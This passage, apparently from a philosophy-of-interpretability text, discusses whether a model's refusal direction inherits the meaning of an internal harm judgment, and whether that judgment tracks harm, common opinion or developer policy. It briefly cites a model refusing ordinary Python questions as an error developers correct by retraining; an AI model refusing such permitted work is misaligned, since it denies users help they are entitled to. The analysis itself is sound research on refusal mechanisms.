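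Geiger and colleagues use inheritance in another sense, suggesting that part of a network inherits its content from the variable it implements in an algorithm. If A's algorithm is "decide whether the request is harmful, then refuse if it is", H implements the judgment of harm and the refusal direction implements the decision to refuse. The direction would then inherit the content of a decision, even though it is a perfect readout of H. They also suggest that if a larger system tends to treat certain outputs as errors, that could help establish which algorithm the network is supposed to follow. That system could be developers who retrain the model whenever it refuses questions about Python.

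Even where it is defensible to say that the refusal direction inherits its meaning from H, it also inherits any uncertainty about what H means. H might represent harm, what people usually call harmful, or what the developers' policy prohibits. All three include bombs and poisons, but they can differ on a lawful drug or a security tool. Showing that H sets the refusal direction does not establish which of the three H or the refusal direction means.
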